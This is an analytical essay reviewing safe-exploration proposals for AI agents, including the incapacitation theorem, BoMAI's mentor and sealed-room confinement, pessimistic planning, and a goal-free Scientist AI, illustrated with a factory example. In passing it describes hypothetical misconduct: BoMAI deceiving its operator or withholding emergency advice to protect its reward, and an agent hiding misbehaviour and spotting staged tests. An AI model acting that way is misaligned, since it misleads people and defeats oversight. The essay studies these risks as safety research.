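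A factory agent could invent a process in the same way. It might learn some chemistry in one set of training episodes and how to design experiments in another, but never have enough time to combine them. If a company then gave it a laboratory and two years to replace the ovens, the calculation for training wouldn't limit what it could discover.

An agent may also have many more chances to discover such a strategy during use than during training. Suppose it trains for a million episodes and then does a hundred million jobs, with the original one-in-ten-million chance of a discovery each time. There is about a 10 per cent chance that the first discovery comes during training and a 90 per cent chance that it comes during use. Longer jobs and better tools would shift the odds further towards use. AI systems' discoveries so far are consistent with this, because most of their mathematical results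 and all their working technologies came during use.

Even without reinforcement, a strategy that an agent discovers while in use could spread. People could copy it, and the agent could reuse it if it kept notes.

The last step of the claim is therefore plausible for strategies that an agent can test quickly on a computer, such as new algorithms, if its training is long and varied enough. It is much less likely to hold for physical technology when training consists mostly of short, simulated tasks. Developers would have to include long projects with real equipment or extremely accurate simulations to make such a discovery likely during training. They might find it cheaper to train the agent on smaller problems and let it invent the new process after it is deployed.

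## How much exploration can be given up without losing usefulness

An agent that has to find new strategies by itself will sometimes try things it can't undo. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that one kind of agent that explores very thoroughly will almost certainly be destroyed or incapacitated. Other researchers have proposed systems that leave the dangerous trials to people, and these proposals help show how much exploration a useful AGI could give up.

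### A lever that nobody has pulled

Suppose an agent runs a factory with a lever that nobody has ever pulled. Running the factory as usual earns it a reward of 0.6 a day. As far as the agent knows, pulling the lever might destroy the agent and end its rewards, or it might bring the maximum reward of 1 every day forever. The agent can't find out what the lever does until someone pulls it.

If the lever is the good kind, an agent that never pulls it loses 0.4 a day forever. So an agent must pull the lever to be certain of eventually doing as well as possible, whichever kind of lever it has.

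The theorem is about agents with this sort of guarantee. An agent with policy π is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment ν whose probabilities a computer could calculate,

V\*(h, ν) − V(π, h, ν) → 0

with probability 1 as time goes on. Here h is everything that has happened so far, V is the reward the agent can expect from that point on, and V\* is what the best possible policy could expect from the same point. Because both values start from the agent's current position, the definition forgives past mistakes. An agent that has destroyed itself counts as optimal, since no policy could now earn it anything.

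Cohen and colleagues show that, with probability 1, such an agent will eventually cause any given event unless the event moves permanently out of its reach. The agent will therefore either destroy itself or lose the ability to. They call this loss incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would have to lose a great many other abilities with it.

The proof assumes that no course of action in the agent's actual environment leads to near-maximum reward forever, but that the agent cannot rule one out. Suppose it has pulled a lever ten times and nothing has happened. In some possible world that has looked the same so far, the eleventh pull brings the maximum reward forever. An agent that stopped at ten would miss that reward, so it has to pull again, and the same argument applies after every later pull. If each pull has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, it has less than a 1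 per cent chance of surviving 500 pulls.

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can always return to any earlier state, which isn't true in a real factory. Without that assumption, even posterior sampling isn't safe. A version of posterior sampling for general environments has a slightly weaker guarantee, that the shortfall disappears on average, and a slightly weaker form of the theorem applies to it.

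### When an agent should stop looking

Nobody has to build an agent with such a guarantee. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, so he gave up the guarantee of finding out.

An agent that weighs the value of information can make the same choice. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions, one that always gives a reward of 0.5 and another that gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is an even chance that this time never comes, and it discounts rewards by 10 per cent per step.

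Trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always taking the safe action, so the agent should explore. But if it tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets no reward, any further trial is worth less than 0.46. The best policy is then to take the safe action forever, even though the uncertain action might have started giving reward at step 101.

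The theorem shows that, in a dangerous enough world, an agent can't both survive in the long run and guarantee that it misses nothing. An agent can do useful work without that guarantee, so the theorem doesn't show that a useful agent must take fatal risks.

### Letting a person explore

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent called BoMAI that leaves all its exploration to a human mentor. Before each episode, BoMAI estimates how much information it would gain, both about the world and about how the mentor behaves, if the mentor chose every action. It then hands over the episode with probability

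min(1, η × expected information gain)

where η is a constant. If η is 0.1 per bit, the mentor takes over 30 per cent of the time when BoMAI expects to learn 3 bits, and 0.1 per cent of the time when it expects to learn 0.01 bits. In all other episodes, BoMAI follows the plan that promises the most reward in that episode according to its most probable model of the world.

Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI will eventually earn at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that it will call on the mentor less and less because it starts with a finite amount to learn. Both results assume that the possibilities BoMAI considers from the start include the real world and how the mentor actually acts.

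When later asked why BoMAI doesn't explore automatically, Cohen answered that the cleverer exploration rules he had considered would make an agent insatiably curious, so it would have to try killing everyone in case that was a cheat code. This is the same problem as the lever, except that it puts everyone else at risk as well as the agent.

A person could instead watch an agent explore and veto any dangerous action. In their paper on the theorem, Cohen and colleagues object that people may fail to recognise a dangerous series of actions, even if they would never carry it out themselves. For example, a factory manager might approve twelve harmless-looking valve settings without realising that together they would burst a pipe.

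BoMAI also depends on confinement. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who is not the mentor. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the remaining steps give zero reward. Since BoMAI plans only for the current episode, gaining power outside the room wouldn't increase the reward it plans for.

But BoMAI could falsely believe, for example, that it would get more reward if it tricked the operator into tampering with its memory after leaving the room. To prevent this, its designers make it favour models that use little memory during an episode. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model in which events outside the room affect the reward would need more memory than the true model. Under that assumption, BoMAI will probably settle on a harmless model eventually, but the designers have only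 informal arguments about what it would do before then.

BoMAI might still invent something. Cohen and colleagues speculate that it could learn enough from the operator's data to propose groundbreaking cancer research, even if its mentor knew little about cancer. Cohen suggests sending in a cancer researcher, who would ask for a proposal, take on the risky work of testing it outside, and return better able to judge the next one.

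The weakness of this arrangement is that BoMAI gets its reward before anyone tests the proposal, so it learns to convince the operator. A commenter gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. Even if the right answer is yes, BoMAI gets more reward by answering no, because a yes would make the operator leave and end its rewards. Cohen accepted that the operator must be able to judge an answer without leaving the room. He also suggested that a machine could make each protein BoMAI designed, measure it and set the reward automatically. That would reward real results only if the test fitted into one episode, and testing a new production process might take months.

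Nobody could run BoMAI as its designers define it, because it would have to simulate the whole world many times. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) still describes BoMAI as impractical.

Cohen and colleagues tested a related agent, Mentee, on a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps. An agent that fell into a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Mentee's mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and more than three agents that explored on their own until they fell into traps. It let the mentor choose only about 7 per cent of its moves. This shows that an agent can outperform a mediocre mentor, but the grid contained nothing to invent, so the test doesn't show whether such an agent would invent technology.

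### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build caution into the agent's planning. Their agent takes its models of the world in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case outcome across those models.

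Suppose the factory's usual schedule earns a reward of 0.5 in every model. A new process would earn 0.9 in model A (80 per cent probability), 0.4 in model B (17 per cent) and nothing in model C (3 per cent), where it would wreck the factory. It would earn about 0.79 on average, so an agent that maximised expected reward would use it.

| Pessimism (β) | Models the agent considers | Worst result of the new process | Agent's own choice |
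|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | A | 0.9 | New process |
| 95% | A and B | 0.4 | Usual schedule |
| 99% | A, B and C | 0 | Usual schedule |

The agent can also let a mentor choose. At each step it randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor, according to its beliefs, and uses them to calculate how much reward the mentor would get. It defers to the mentor if that reward exceeds the worst-case estimate for its own plan by more than a random margin, or if every plan of its own might get no reward. Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent also eventually does at least as well as its mentor and defers less and less often.

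They also prove a result about events that have never happened before. For any such event E that the agent's models are able to detect, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w

where w is the probability the agent gives at the start to a world just like the real one, except that all rewards stop once E happens. The proof turns the argument about the lever around. An agent that must miss nothing keeps pulling the lever because the next pull might bring endless reward, while a pessimistic agent leaves it alone because a pull might end all reward.

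The designers don't have to describe E, so the result covers disasters that nobody has thought of. But it also covers breakthroughs. The first batch made without an oven has never happened before, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave it to the mentor. If the mentor tried the process and it worked, the agent could learn to run it better than the mentor.

A less pessimistic agent is freer to invent, but its guarantee is weaker. If w is one in a million, the agent needs a β of 99.999999 per cent to be 99 per cent sure of never causing E. With a β of 99 per cent, the formula guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that such an agent could still outperform people, because people often fail to use patterns that are at least 99 per cent likely to be real. The agent might invent something if well-established facts implied that it would work, but it would avoid a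 trial if its plausible models predicted different outcomes.

Cohen and Hutter's algorithm is feasible only with a very simple set of models, so they have no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind. They leave it to later work to find approximations that keep the guarantees.

### Proposing experiments without running them

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system with no goals in the world. One part of this "Scientist AI" would generate theories to explain its data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Training would use fixed data and change only the system's own settings, and the system would start each question with no memory of earlier ones.

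The system would still choose experiments by their expected information gain. Suppose it is unsure whether the oven hardens the factory's goods through a chemical reaction or only by driving out water. It could propose drying some goods in a vacuum without heat. If they hardened, that would be evidence that removing the water is enough, and the factory would have the beginnings of a process that doesn't need ovens.

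Nobody could list every possible experiment, so Bengio and colleagues plan to train a generator that proposes the informative ones most often. The system would produce its own training data by picking a candidate experiment and a relevant theory, generating a hypothetical result that fits the theory, and calculating how much that result would change its beliefs. A second network would learn from many such examples to estimate an experiment's information gain, and the generator would learn from those estimates. People would then run or simulate the proposed experiments and add the results to the data.

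Another copy of the system would check each proposed experiment for danger. It would consider the plausible ways to interpret a safety rule, estimate the probability that the experiment breaks the rule under at least one of them, and reject the experiment if that probability was too high.

Here, the quantity that Cohen thought would make an agent insatiably curious would serve only to rank suggestions for people to consider. If this worked, it would be a strong example of directed exploration without an agent that seeks novelty in the world. A Scientist AI could plausibly contribute to an invention while people ran the risky trials and decided which questions were worth asking.

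Bengio and colleagues accept that the danger could come back if people asked the system for plans of action instead of explanations. Asking for a cheap way to make the goods without ovens is close to asking for such a plan. Their proposal, from February 2025, is a research plan, so it isn't evidence that such a system would discover anything. But they point to narrower systems, such as those that predict how proteins fold, that have already helped science without acting as general agents.

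### What caution costs

All these proposals restrict unfamiliar actions, which the most ambitious work needs. The restriction matters little for work that repeats or adapts known methods, but it could rule out the only experiment that would solve an open problem. There is some evidence that agents can be too cautious. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which agents that always planned for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

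One reply is that a system can explore ideas freely in thought or simulation while people restrict what it does. Cohen and colleagues list simulation among the established approaches to safe exploration. Their example is driving, where a simulated crash hurts no one.

Suppose, for illustration, that a system generates 1,000 new processes, of which one works. A working process passes its simulation 90 per cent of the time, and a useless one passes 5 per cent of the time. If people tested only the processes that passed, they would test about 51 instead of 1,000 and still have a 90 per cent chance of finding the one that works.

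This reply is good when existing knowledge is enough to predict the result, but much weaker when success depends on an unknown fact. The working process might rely on a reaction that is missing from the simulator and that only a real experiment could reveal. The simulator would then be no more likely to approve that process than a useless one, and the process might have only a 5 per cent chance of reaching a real test.

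That experiment needn't be dangerous, though, because people can recover from some trials even when they are new. A chemist can mix two substances that nobody has mixed before, using a few drops behind a screen. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents letting children risk a broken arm but not a broken neck. Some of the methods they review allow an agent to take only actions it can probably reverse. Under such a rule, the factory agent could test a new process on one tray of goods, as long as a failure wouldn't damage anything else.

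Gwern argues that relying on people slows tool AIs down, but the size of the delay depends on the experiment. An agent that ran a three-year vaccine trial itself would hardly finish sooner, because it would still have to wait and see who falls ill. But if an experiment takes ten seconds on a computer, waiting for a person to approve it could make the research hundreds of times slower. Fortunately, many of these quick experiments can't damage anything outside the computer, as long as the system can't reach other machines from it.

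A few inventions may need a trial that is both large and irreversible, such as releasing a new organism into the wild. The designs that hand trials to people still allow such trials, because people could decide to go ahead. These designs make the trial safer only by giving people better predictions of what might happen.

### Training an agent to be cautious

Developers could also take an ordinary agent and penalise it whenever it did something reckless. Cotra doubts that this would be enough for an AI as capable as Alex, the imaginary system in her essay. People can penalise only the attempts they notice, so Alex might learn to wait until it was confident of success. Developers could stage false opportunities to misbehave and penalise Alex for taking them, but it might learn to tell these from real ones.

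Her argument is strongest for an agent that would gain by hiding its intentions. An agent that cracks ovens out of clumsiness has no reason to hide them, and everyone can see the damage, so penalties might work well. But if the factory's managers penalise every spoiled tray, the agent may learn to avoid even the small, reversible experiments that they want it to run.
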